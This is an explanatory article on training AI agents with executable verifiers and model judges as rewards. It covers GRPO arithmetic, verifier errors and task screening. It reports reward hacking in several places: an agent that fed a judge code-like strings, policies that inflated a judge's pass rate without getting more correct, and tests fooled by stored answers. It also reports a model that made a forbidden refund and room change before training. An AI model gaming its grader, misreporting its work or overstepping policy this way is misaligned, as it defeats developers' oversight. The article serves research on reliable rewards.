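# Executable verifiers instead of model judges as rewards for training AI agents: design constraints and failure modes

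## How a checking program becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task several times, a checking procedure scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure can simply compare a final number with an answer key, or it can run a software test suite, check a proof, or compare a database with the state it should have reached. *What is RLVR?*, a reference book by Kyars, lists the method's range as mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments.

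An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs shell commands, edits files or calls functions that change stored records, reads the output, and chooses its next action. Developers mostly score an agent by the files or records it leaves behind, and they have two kinds of grader for this. An executable verifier is a program that runs the result or inspects the final state and returns pass or fail. A model judge is a second language model that reads the attempt and grades it. Some developers let only executable verifiers set the reward. The arguments for and against this restriction depend on how the training calculation uses a verdict and how a mistaken verdict affects it.

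### The parts of a training task

The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible attempts, so the same instruction will usually produce a different attempt each time. A rollout is one complete attempt, including every command and every output up to the final submission. The environment consists of the task instruction, the files and tools the agent can act on, and the verifier, which turns the finished rollout into a reward. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which workers collect rollouts, evaluators score them, a learner updates the policy, and the updated policy produces the next batch.

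A small repair task shows how the parts fit together. The agent receives this Python function:

```python
def to_seconds(text):
    size = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    return int(text[:-1]) * size[text[-1]]
```

The function turns a duration into seconds, but it can read only one number followed by one unit. The agent's instruction is to make it handle combined durations as well. The verifier runs three tests: "2h" must give 7200, "45m" must give 2700, and "1h30m" must give 5400. It returns 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. In the initial state, the code passes on "2h" and "45m" but crashes on "1h30m" because "1h30" is not a number, so the verifier returns 0. The developer also keeps a reference solution, a repair known to be correct, hidden from the agent.

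The tests check only what the function returns. One rollout may split the text with a pattern match and another may read it character by character, and both receive a reward of 1 if the numbers are correct. The Sudoku environment in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) allows the same freedom. Its verifier checks a finished grid against the rules of the puzzle rather than against a stored solution, since many solutions may exist. *RLVE* also notes that checking can be far easier than solving. The environment needs no Sudoku solver, because its generator makes puzzles by blanking out cells in a complete grid.

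Software tasks in current training runs have the same structure on a larger scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes packaging each task as a container image, a frozen copy of a working computer setup, along with a problem statement, a snapshot of the code repository, a reference implementation and a verifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public repositories. The agent runs shell commands in a sandbox with no network connection, and the reward is 1 if the repository's test suite passes and 0 otherwise. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, every trial starts in a fresh sandbox. Without that isolation, a file left over from one attempt could change the score of the next and make comparisons between them unreliable.

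### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common training rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works by comparing attempts. A raw reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because the policy might always solve that task. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) therefore train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the policy's expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each reward with the average over several attempts at the same task.

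A step on the duration task begins with sampling. The policy produces a group of, say, eight rollouts, all from the same instruction and the same initial state. The verifier then runs the three tests on each of the eight edited functions. Suppose three rollouts pass and five fail, so that the rewards are three ones and five zeros. The next operation turns each reward into a group-relative advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

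$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size and $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ rollouts pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or 0.484. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each failing rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

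Software packages calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by seven instead of eight would give a standard deviation of 0.518 and advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. The signs and the ratio between the two advantages would stay the same.

The size of an advantage depends on how unusual the result was within its group:

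| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

Finally, the learner updates the model. For every rollout, it computes the change in the model's parameters that would make that rollout more probable and multiplies this change by the advantage, so a positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it. In the outcome-based version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or piece of a word the model produced) in a rollout has the same advantage. A passing rollout on the duration task may include a pointless directory listing and a misspelled command before the correct edit, and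 every token in it receives +1.29. Only averaging over many groups separates the useful actions from the incidental ones.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the eight pushes amount to together. The three passes carry a combined weight of 3 × 1.29/8 = 0.484, and the five failures carry 5 × 0.77/8, also 0.484. The update is thus the standard deviation multiplied by a contrast: the average direction of the passing rollouts minus the average direction of the failing ones. In symbols,

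$$g = \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the two average directions. A single pass among eight gets a strong individual push, +2.65, but the group as a whole moves the policy less than an evenly split group would, other things being equal.

The identity is exact for a first update with pass-or-fail rewards. It leaves out two limits that full training usually adds. Clipping removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. After each update, the new policy samples fresh rollouts and the cycle repeats. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports drawing 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Reflection AI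 generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks for Beam.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean (0 or 1, respectively), so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

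If a policy solves a task with probability $p$, the $G$ attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is about 2% at the worked example's 37.5% success rate and about 66% at a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using solve rates measured from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would not. About 11% of the problems had been solved every time or never, and larger groups do not help with those. The calculation uses fixed solve rates, but in a real run the proportion of problems that yield no signal shifts as the policy improves.

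Developers respond in several ways. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples more groups than it needs and discards those in which every attempt earned the same reward. Zeng and colleagues generate problems with a program and make an environment harder once the policy solves 90% of problems at the current top level, for instance by lengthening the lists it must sort. Reflection AI cut a pool of several million candidate tasks to nearly one million, in part by removing tasks on which most or all of the policy's attempts earned zero, or most or all earned full marks.

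A row of eight zeros can have several causes. The task may be too hard for the policy, the instruction may omit something the tests require, or the sandbox may impose a memory limit that no solution can meet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists missing context, strict resource limits and impossible questions among the defects that make a task look harder than it is. The advantages come out the same in all these cases, so finding the defect requires inspecting the task separately.

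### False positives and false negatives

A verifier that splits the group can still split it wrongly. A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier passes, such as a function for the duration task that stores the three test inputs with their answers and returns 0 for everything else. A false negative is a correct solution that the verifier fails. For example, if the tests compared printed text instead of numbers, a correct function that printed "5400.0" would fail against an expected "5400".

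*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines two error rates. The false positive rate is the probability that a wrong solution is rewarded, and the false negative rate is the probability that a correct solution is not. The rates have different denominators (wrong solutions and correct solutions), so the share of rollouts that pass is not enough to calculate either. Both rates also depend on what counts as correct. If the developer wants valid reasoning and the verifier checks only the final answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. The verifier gap is the difference between what the verifier rewards and what the task requires.

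Suppose that, in the group of eight, one of the three passing functions is the stored-answer version and one of the five failing functions was correct but ran into a time limit. Three of the eight solutions are then correct and five are wrong, so the false positive rate is one in five and the false negative rate is one in three. The rewards are still the same as in a group without errors, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The stored-answer function receives +1.29, the same as the two correct repairs, and the correct but slow function receives −0.77. Over many steps, the damage depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce the error.

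Both errors occur in verifiers that developers use. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and passed no wrong ones. When software tests err, they tend to accept wrong code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of SWE-bench, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. That figure is the share of tasks whose tests a determined search could defeat, not the rate at which ordinary wrong attempts pass.

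### From mathematics answers to files and databases

The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, scores each output. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics, along with instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as a minimum word count. After training with PPO, accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed at 93.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

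The practice predates its name. *Tulu 3* credits earlier work that used answer matching for mathematics and execution feedback for code, and leaves more complex verifiers to future work. GRPO originally took its scores from a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* combined group-relative advantages with rule-based checks at scale, matching final answers in mathematics, running test cases for programming problems, and adding a reward for the required output format. Its developers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

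A verifier for agents checks what the agent did rather than a line of text. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin et al., 2026) trains agents that change stored records, and gives the example of a request to update Alice's address. An agent might call every tool without an error message but change Bob's address instead. Checking only that each call succeeded would miss this mistake, and checking against a fixed list of calls may reject a different sequence that leads to the right result. *StateForge* instead compares changes to the database. It runs a reference sequence of calls once, records the difference between the database before and after, and keeps that difference hidden as the target. Each rollout starts from its own copy of the initial database, and the verifier computes what the rollout changed.

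Their reward is graded: the number of correct changes divided by the sum of the number of required changes and a penalty for unrequested ones. If each address is a single field, updating only Alice's earns 1, updating both Alice's and Bob's earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and updating only Bob's earns 0. This score makes up nine tenths of the final reward, and the remaining tenth depends on whether the tool calls are well formed. The advantage formula needs no change, because a mean and a standard deviation can be computed for fractions as well as for zeros and ones.

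A developer who can check the database with code can still let a model make the final decision. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 synthetic environments backed by databases and generated code for each task that inspects the records before and after the agent acts. A model judge then reads the code's findings and the record of the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. They used a judge because the database state alone does not always show success, and because rigid checks produce false positives and false negatives when a service times out or only partly updates its records.

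## The argument for refusing model judges

*Agent World Model* uses models both to write the code that inspects the database and to give the verdict. Developers who refuse model judges object to the second use, because the verdict sets the reward. Models can do four jobs in grading, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

A model judge grades every rollout, and the advantage calculation uses that grade directly. If the judge overrates a certain kind of output, the update makes that kind of output more common in the next batch.

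A model can also filter tasks before training starts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for training and testing business agents. To choose training tasks, they ran the policy several times on each candidate, and for their largest run they also used GPT-5.4 to check which tasks were solvable. A poor filter wastes compute on broken tasks or throws away good ones, but the policy is never rewarded for influencing the selection, because it ends before training begins.

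Model judges can also watch rollouts for cheating and report suspicious ones to people. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025), in which model judges detected unambiguous reward hacking well. A judge used this way can be useful even if many of its alarms are false. Li and colleagues had two models check messages from ThinkingBox's simulated users for invented facts, and two people then reviewed a sample. The reviewers agreed with the models on all 60 cleared messages but on only about half of the 60 flagged ones. Such false alarms take up reviewers' time. If a developer starts deducting reward for each alarm, however, the judge becomes part of the reward, and training favors cheating that it misses.

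Finally, a model can write the test code. People can then look for mistakes by reading and running that code, and the policy's output never reaches the model that wrote it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called Eureka, which takes reward code from a language model and keeps it only if training with it measurably improves the result.

The refusal concerns the model that pays the reward. The argument for it has four premises:

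1. Training finds outputs that its grader overrates.
2. A judge reads text that the policy wrote, so the policy can sway it by means unrelated to the task.
3. People can inspect, reproduce and repair a program's errors.
4. Programs are cheaper than judges and stay fixed during training.

*DeepSeek-R1* was an early and influential statement of the argument, in January 2025. It reported that policies had exploited learned reward models, and that retraining a reward model takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. A reward model is trained to output a score, whereas a model judge is usually a general language model following grading instructions, so this evidence counts against judges only if policies can exploit them too.

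### Training finds outputs that the grader overrates

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether they do. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Zhou used direct preference optimization, rather than GRPO, to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, making the accepted ones more probable relative to the rejected ones. Zhou also checked every final answer against the correct one, but did not use the results in judging or training. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using an answer format that left it little room to reason.

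During training, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. The share of answers that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The pass rate depends on three quantities. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ its false positive rate, then the pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)f$$

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Since 20.9% of the answers were correct, it accepted 71.6% overall. In the most conservative of the three runs, training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to 90.6%. These accepted wrong answers were cleanly structured and shorter on average than before training, but their arithmetic was wrong.

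Zhou also ran the same training with the exact-match check as the reward. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This is direct evidence for preferring a program, since only the grader changed. However, school mathematics is an easy case for a program because each problem has one short answer that the developer already has.

The formula shows when a judge can do little harm. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives

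$$p-a=(1-a)f-a(1-t)\leq 1-a$$

so the judge can overstate the policy's success by at most the policy's own failure rate. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the starting accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was −0.041, meaning that the judge was slightly too strict. A strict judge also helps at lower accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the inflation was weaker when Zhou used it as both policy and judge.

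That protection is weakest on the tasks developers most want for training. Groups with identical rewards provide no training signal, so developers look for tasks that the policy often fails. Li and colleagues sorted tasks into bands by estimated success rate, and their largest run used the bands from 8% to 90%. On a task that the policy solves half the time, the bound allows a gap of 0.5.

Training also finds outputs that a weak test suite scores too highly, so the argument so far does not favor programs in general. A general case for programs has to rest on differences in how programs and model judges fail.

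### A judge reads what the policy wrote

An agent found such a failure in a training run at Meta. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks on a simulated phone with email, chats, a calendar and other apps. Most of its verifier is a program. It compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions, and checks their order and, where it matters, their timing. Some values must match exactly, such as the identifier of the email being answered. The wording of a message can vary, so a model judge decides whether the agent's text is equivalent to the reference text.

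In the search tasks, the only required action of this kind was the message giving the user the answer, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In their example, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent template commands for counting events, without a name, and the judge accepted the message.

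The exploit needed only one model-graded field inside a mostly executable verifier. Even so, combining the judge with executable checks made it much more precise. On 450 hand-labeled trajectories, a judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the trajectories it passed were failures. The mixed verifier, which used the same Llama 3.3 70B model only for the flexible fields, had a precision of 0.99. Those trajectories came from ordinary runs by various models, though, and a policy that trains against the verifier can produce messages unlike any in them.

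Judges also fail when no model is being trained against them. Zhou cites a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues in which strong judges gave false positives to trivial surface tokens with no solution. Other researchers have since trained judges to resist that particular attack. Ding and colleagues report a similar weakness in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

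Models can also misjudge code when they read it without running it. In another of Zhou's tests, Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to programming problems and judged them without executing them. About 30% of the solutions passed hidden unit tests, but the model accepted about 58%. It tended to accept programs that were well-structured but incorrect.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Zhou gave the trained policy's mathematics answers to judges from other model families, to larger judges, and to a panel that accepted an answer only if all three of its members did:

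| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

If the panel's three members had erred independently, they would all have accepted a wrong answer 47% of the time after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They actually did so 55% of the time, because the same plausible answers tended to mislead all three. Training directly against a panel did not help either.

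Another of Zhou's results counts against refusing model judges. Telling the judge to solve the problem again left its false positive rate at 0.719. Making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer cut the rate to 0.012, even with the policy's answer still in view. A judge that commits independently and accepts only an exact match passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 0.07. When this procedure was used as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout.

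So a judge can read the policy's text without being swayed by it. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare exactly. The judge is then in effect writing an answer key, and a program could do the comparison. It is hard to see how to extend this to software repair, where two correct patches may have almost no lines in common.

### Grading the records instead of the reply

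Most ThinkingBox verdicts do not depend on the agent's prose. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes the approach as grading agents on the records they leave behind rather than the sentences they write. In an example from Microsoft, an agent told a hotel guest that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. A grader that saw only the final reply might have passed the attempt.

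In ThinkingBox, as in *StateForge*, every attempt starts from its own copy of the database, and a program compares the outcome with a hidden target. The agent talks to a user simulated by a language model and calls tools that read or change the records. Missing changes, wrong values and extra changes all lead to failure. However, ThinkingBox gives no partial credit, because it multiplies its pass-or-fail checks together and a single failed check makes the reward 0.

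Microsoft then used these verdicts as the reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on 187 tasks outside the benchmark. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes one benchmark task before and after training. A traveler asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the model changed the room anyway, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveler it was done. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, out of 507.

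The share of all attempts that passed rose less steeply, from 51.70% to 60.78%. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary of the work, the number of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training mostly made the model succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve. The same summary notes a disagreement over how far the result generalizes. Microsoft's post describes the benchmark as outside the domains of the training tasks, while the notes in the code repository describe new tasks from the same domains. Microsoft has not released the 187 tasks, so outsiders can't check which description is correct.

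These figures show that a reward based on database state can train an agent, but not that it beats a judge, because Microsoft reports no matching run with a judge as the reward. In 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, ThinkingBox also uses a model judge to check the final reply for something the database can't show, such as whether the agent revealed confidential information about a hotel. The training setup lists GPT-5 Chat as both simulated user and judge, so some of the training reward may also have depended on a model.

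For the other 477 tasks, the reply has no effect on the score, so an agent that makes the right changes and then misreports them to the user can still pass. Li and colleagues accept this because judging every reply would bring the judge's variance back into the verdict. An agent can't persuade a grader that ignores its reply, but it also has no incentive to report its work accurately.

### Inspecting and repairing a program's errors

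An executable verifier that passes a wrong solution will normally pass it again, so a developer can rerun the case and find the responsible check. ThinkingBox makes this fairly easy for databases because its test runner lists the fields where the final state differs from the target.

Zhang showed that some of this work can happen before training. The tasks were short Python problems from MBPP, a collection with about three tests per problem. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 solutions from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set of about 105 generated tests. Zhang then trained on the original tests and counted the solutions of this kind that earned reward. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty, so 16 samples per task were enough to show roughly where the tests would reward such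 solutions.

Repairing a verifier can mean changing what it measures. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, trained a model to translate questions into database queries. The usual executable reward runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results, but queries with different meanings can return the same results. If no order is dated January 1, a query for orders after that date returns the same rows as a query for orders on or after it. Zhu and colleagues also found that the usual reward doesn't measure whether the model used background knowledge supplied with the question. They reshaped the reward, had experts verify the training data, and reported accuracy above the human score of 92.96% on the BIRD benchmark. Because they changed the data as well, the final score doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

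However, reproducibility is a liability unless developers audit their tests, because they repair only the errors they look for. The wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified accepts were found in a deliberate search. An error that stays in the tests rewards the same wrong program on every rollout, whereas random errors tend to average out. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Zhang cites, training lost little with up to 15% random errors or with noise from a model judge.

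Developers can test and repair judges too. Froger and colleagues altered reference solutions in ways known to preserve or break correctness, then checked whether their verifier's verdicts were right. They also stopped the template exploit by adding a check of the message's style, which the model also judged, and reported no further reward hacking.

If a program requires one particular email identifier, a developer can tell from the code that every other identifier will fail. A style check that rejects template commands doesn't guarantee that other strange messages will fail. Froger and colleagues note that their altered solutions catch only behavior they had anticipated. A complicated test suite has the same limit, because its developers can't foresee every wrong program. Programs therefore have the clearest advantage over model judges when the check is simple, as with an exact value or a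 complete comparison of records.

### Cost and stability

The cost of a model judge depends on the number of rollouts it has to score. Microsoft's main ThinkingBox run scheduled 18 groups of eight rollouts per step, or 7,200 rollouts over 50 steps, and calling a judge once for each would have been a modest expense. Beam had more than 100 million rollouts, each of which would also have needed a call.

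Removing the judge doesn't necessarily remove all model calls, since a model may also play the user. In the ThinkingBox benchmark, the simulated user could send up to ten follow-up messages per attempt, while the judge, on tasks that had one, could write at most 128 tokens per reply. Executable checks also take resources, since a software task needs a working copy of the repository and time to run its tests. A short judge call could use fewer resources than running a large test suite.

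Model judges and executable verifiers also differ less in stability than it seems. A developer who keeps a copy of the judge's weights and turns off random sampling has a grader that changes little from one day to the next. Grading can change more when the developer has to replace the model, for instance because a provider withdraws it. Froger and colleagues wrote their prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave a recall of 0.95, meaning that the verifier accepted 95% of correct trajectories. When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given the same prompts, precision barely changed but recall fell to 0.89, so the share of correct trajectories that earned no reward roughly doubled, from 5% to 11%.

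If a grader stays fixed throughout training, the policy can also exploit the same flaw thousands of times. DeepSeek's developers noted that retraining a reward model takes resources. A test suite with a known flaw needs updating too, but this is usually simpler because a developer can add a test for the flaw and rerun the old solutions.

### What is left of the argument

The strongest reason to refuse model judges is that the policy can influence the judge instead of doing the work. The agent in *Gaia2* influenced its judge during actual training, through a single text field. Zhou's experiments show the same problem under more controlled conditions, but with small models and mostly school mathematics. Neither supports the claim that every judge will ruin training, and the judge that committed to its own answer first is a clear exception.

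The case for refusing model judges is limited to tasks whose result a simple program can check in full. If the request is to change one booking and nothing else, the program can check the database to see whether the agent did that. Adding a judge's opinion of the agent's closing message could only give the agent a way to pass without making the change. The developer still has to audit the program, or the agent may find an equally easy way to pass its tests without doing the task.

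The rule gives little guidance on work whose result lies partly in words or appearance, such as an explanation to a customer or the design of a web page. Refusing a judge there means leaving that part ungraded or dropping the task. Li and colleagues, for example, excluded workflows with several defensible outcomes from ThinkingBox because each task needs a single correct final state. An agent trained only on such tasks gets no practice in choosing between acceptable outcomes.

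## Compilation, a failing initial state, a passing reference solution and repeatable verdicts

A developer who uses only programs to set the reward has to test those programs before training starts. Four checks take little effort: building the code, running the verifier on the untouched environment, running it on the reference solution, and repeating both runs from a clean state. None of them requires attempts that people have labeled right or wrong. In their survey of training operations, Zhang and colleagues divide the upkeep of program verifiers into execution reliability, specification adequacy (whether the checks measure what the task requires) and verifier integrity (whether they withstand tampering). The four checks mostly concern execution reliability.

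### Compilation

For the duration task, this check is almost trivial. Python normally needs no separate build step, so the developer imports the file that contains `to_seconds` and has the test runner load the three tests. A syntax error or a missing package makes the check fail. A function that returns 0 for every input would still pass, so passing doesn't show that the function works correctly.

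Real repositories fail this check more often, because each has its own dependencies and build tools. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba's Qwen team that turns accepted GitHub code changes into training tasks. In a test on 320 changes, the team's own model produced a working environment with an acceptable verifier for 85% of the Python projects but 57.5% of the C or C++ projects.

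A program that compiles can still run out of time or memory. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts programming problems into environments where the agent has to call tools, and screens out compilation errors, timeouts and memory failures.

Some verifiers compile every rollout, even though this takes time. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on an accelerator chip. Their verifier analyzes the source code without running it, compiles the kernel, compares its outputs with those of a reference, and then measures its speed. It stops at the first stage that fails, so it spends no time benchmarking kernels that fail an earlier check.

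The reward gives 0.02 for passing the source analysis, 0.15 for compiling, up to 0.73 for correct outputs and up to 0.40 for speed. A kernel that compiles but gets every output wrong earns 0.17 out of a possible 1.30. This separates rollouts that would otherwise all score zero, but it also rewards code that merely compiles. The source analysis limits this problem by rejecting kernels that could compile but are empty, are never called by the program, or leave part of the calculation to an existing library.

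### A failing initial state

Next, the developer runs the verifier on the environment before the agent acts, and the environment must fail. The original duration function crashes on "1h30m", so the verifier returns 0. If it returned 1, the agent could earn the reward by submitting nothing. The verifier can return 1 at this stage if the repository snapshot already contains the fix, or if the test command finds no tests and reports success.

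Two of the three duration tests, those for "2h" and "45m", pass in the initial state. That is harmless here because the reward requires all three to pass, and these two catch a repair that breaks what already worked. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, the untouched code would score 2/3. A graded reward needs a baseline so that doing nothing useful scores zero.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, build such a baseline into the reward. They start from a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each day, and solve it before generating the environment around it. The solution gives the best achievable result $u^*$, and a simple fixed strategy gives a default result $u_0$. An agent that achieves $u$ receives

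$$r=\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In their example of a hardware warehouse, the default earns 22.74 and the optimum 45.01. An agent that earned 40 would receive 17.26/22.27, or 0.78, and one that did no better than the default would receive 0.

In some tasks, every test should fail at the start. The benchmark *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The agent starts with no source code, so a test that passes without a real program checks nothing. Yang and colleagues discard every test that a dummy program passes or that the original program does not pass consistently. They note that the same pipeline can also produce training tasks.

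The dummy program doesn't catch every weak test. If a test only checks that the output contains the word "error", a dummy that prints nothing fails and the original program passes, but many broken programs would pass too. Yang and colleagues therefore also run a tool that flags tests with weak conditions, such as those that match only a short piece of text or check only the program's exit code. An agent then rewrites the flagged tests.

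A failing initial state also doesn't show why the verifier failed. If the sandbox lacks a package that the tests need, the verifier returns 0 for the original duration function and for any repair.

### A passing reference solution

Running the verifier on the reference solution exposes the missing package. The developer applies the hidden repair to a fresh copy of the duration task, runs the three tests and requires a reward of 1. A pass shows that at least one submission can earn the reward with the installed software and within the time and memory limits. The run also catches some wrong expected values. If someone had typed 5040 instead of 5400 for "1h30m", the initial code would still fail, and only the reference run would reveal the mistake.

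When the reference solution fails, the task or the developer's copy of the environment may be at fault. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, classifies these cases as staging failures and excludes the tasks. The same screening found defects in the official verifiers of established benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues combine the initial and reference checks by requiring the verifier to fail before the fix and pass after it. A language model first splits each accepted code change into the fix and its tests. A building agent then sets up the repository and writes a verification script. The agent can switch between the buggy and fixed versions, and it must write another script if the first gives the wrong result on either. On a held-out set of changes, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The full pipeline produced 807,693 tasks.

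Chen and colleagues do not consider the rule sufficient, because a script can satisfy it without running the project's code. One generated script searched a Scala project's source files for code patterns expected in the fix. A language model therefore reads each script and rejects those that only search for text. In the test on 320 changes, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions for 85.0% of the changes, but scripts that also passed this inspection for only 77.8%. The inspecting model thus rejected about one in twelve of the scripts that satisfied the rule.

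Du and colleagues had correct code for each original programming problem, but they needed a reference solution that used the agent's tools, which might be inadequate. They asked a language model to write ten programs that call the tools, and accepted an environment if at least one program passed all the unit tests. One success proves that the tools are adequate for those tests, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that they are inadequate. If each program had an independent 20% chance of success, the procedure would discard 11% of solvable environments, and at a 5% chance it would discard 60%. The solvable environments it discarded would mostly be the hardest ones.

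The model that wrote those programs also saw example tool outputs that Du and colleagues withhold from the agent during training. The agent has to discover the output format by trial, so an environment that the model could solve can be much harder for the agent.

The same gap exists wherever the person who wrote the reference solution knew something that the instruction omits. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes instructions that consist of a few words or refer to private Slack discussions, as well as tests whose expected output contains a typo. An agent that spells the word correctly fails such a test, even though a reference solution with the same typo passes.

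The Qwen team uses a model to look for mismatches between tests and instructions before training, with moderate success. Its best configuration reached an F1 score of 81%, a measure that combines precision and recall. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were low quality much more often than those it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and left a third about the same.

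### Websites where half the tasks were impossible

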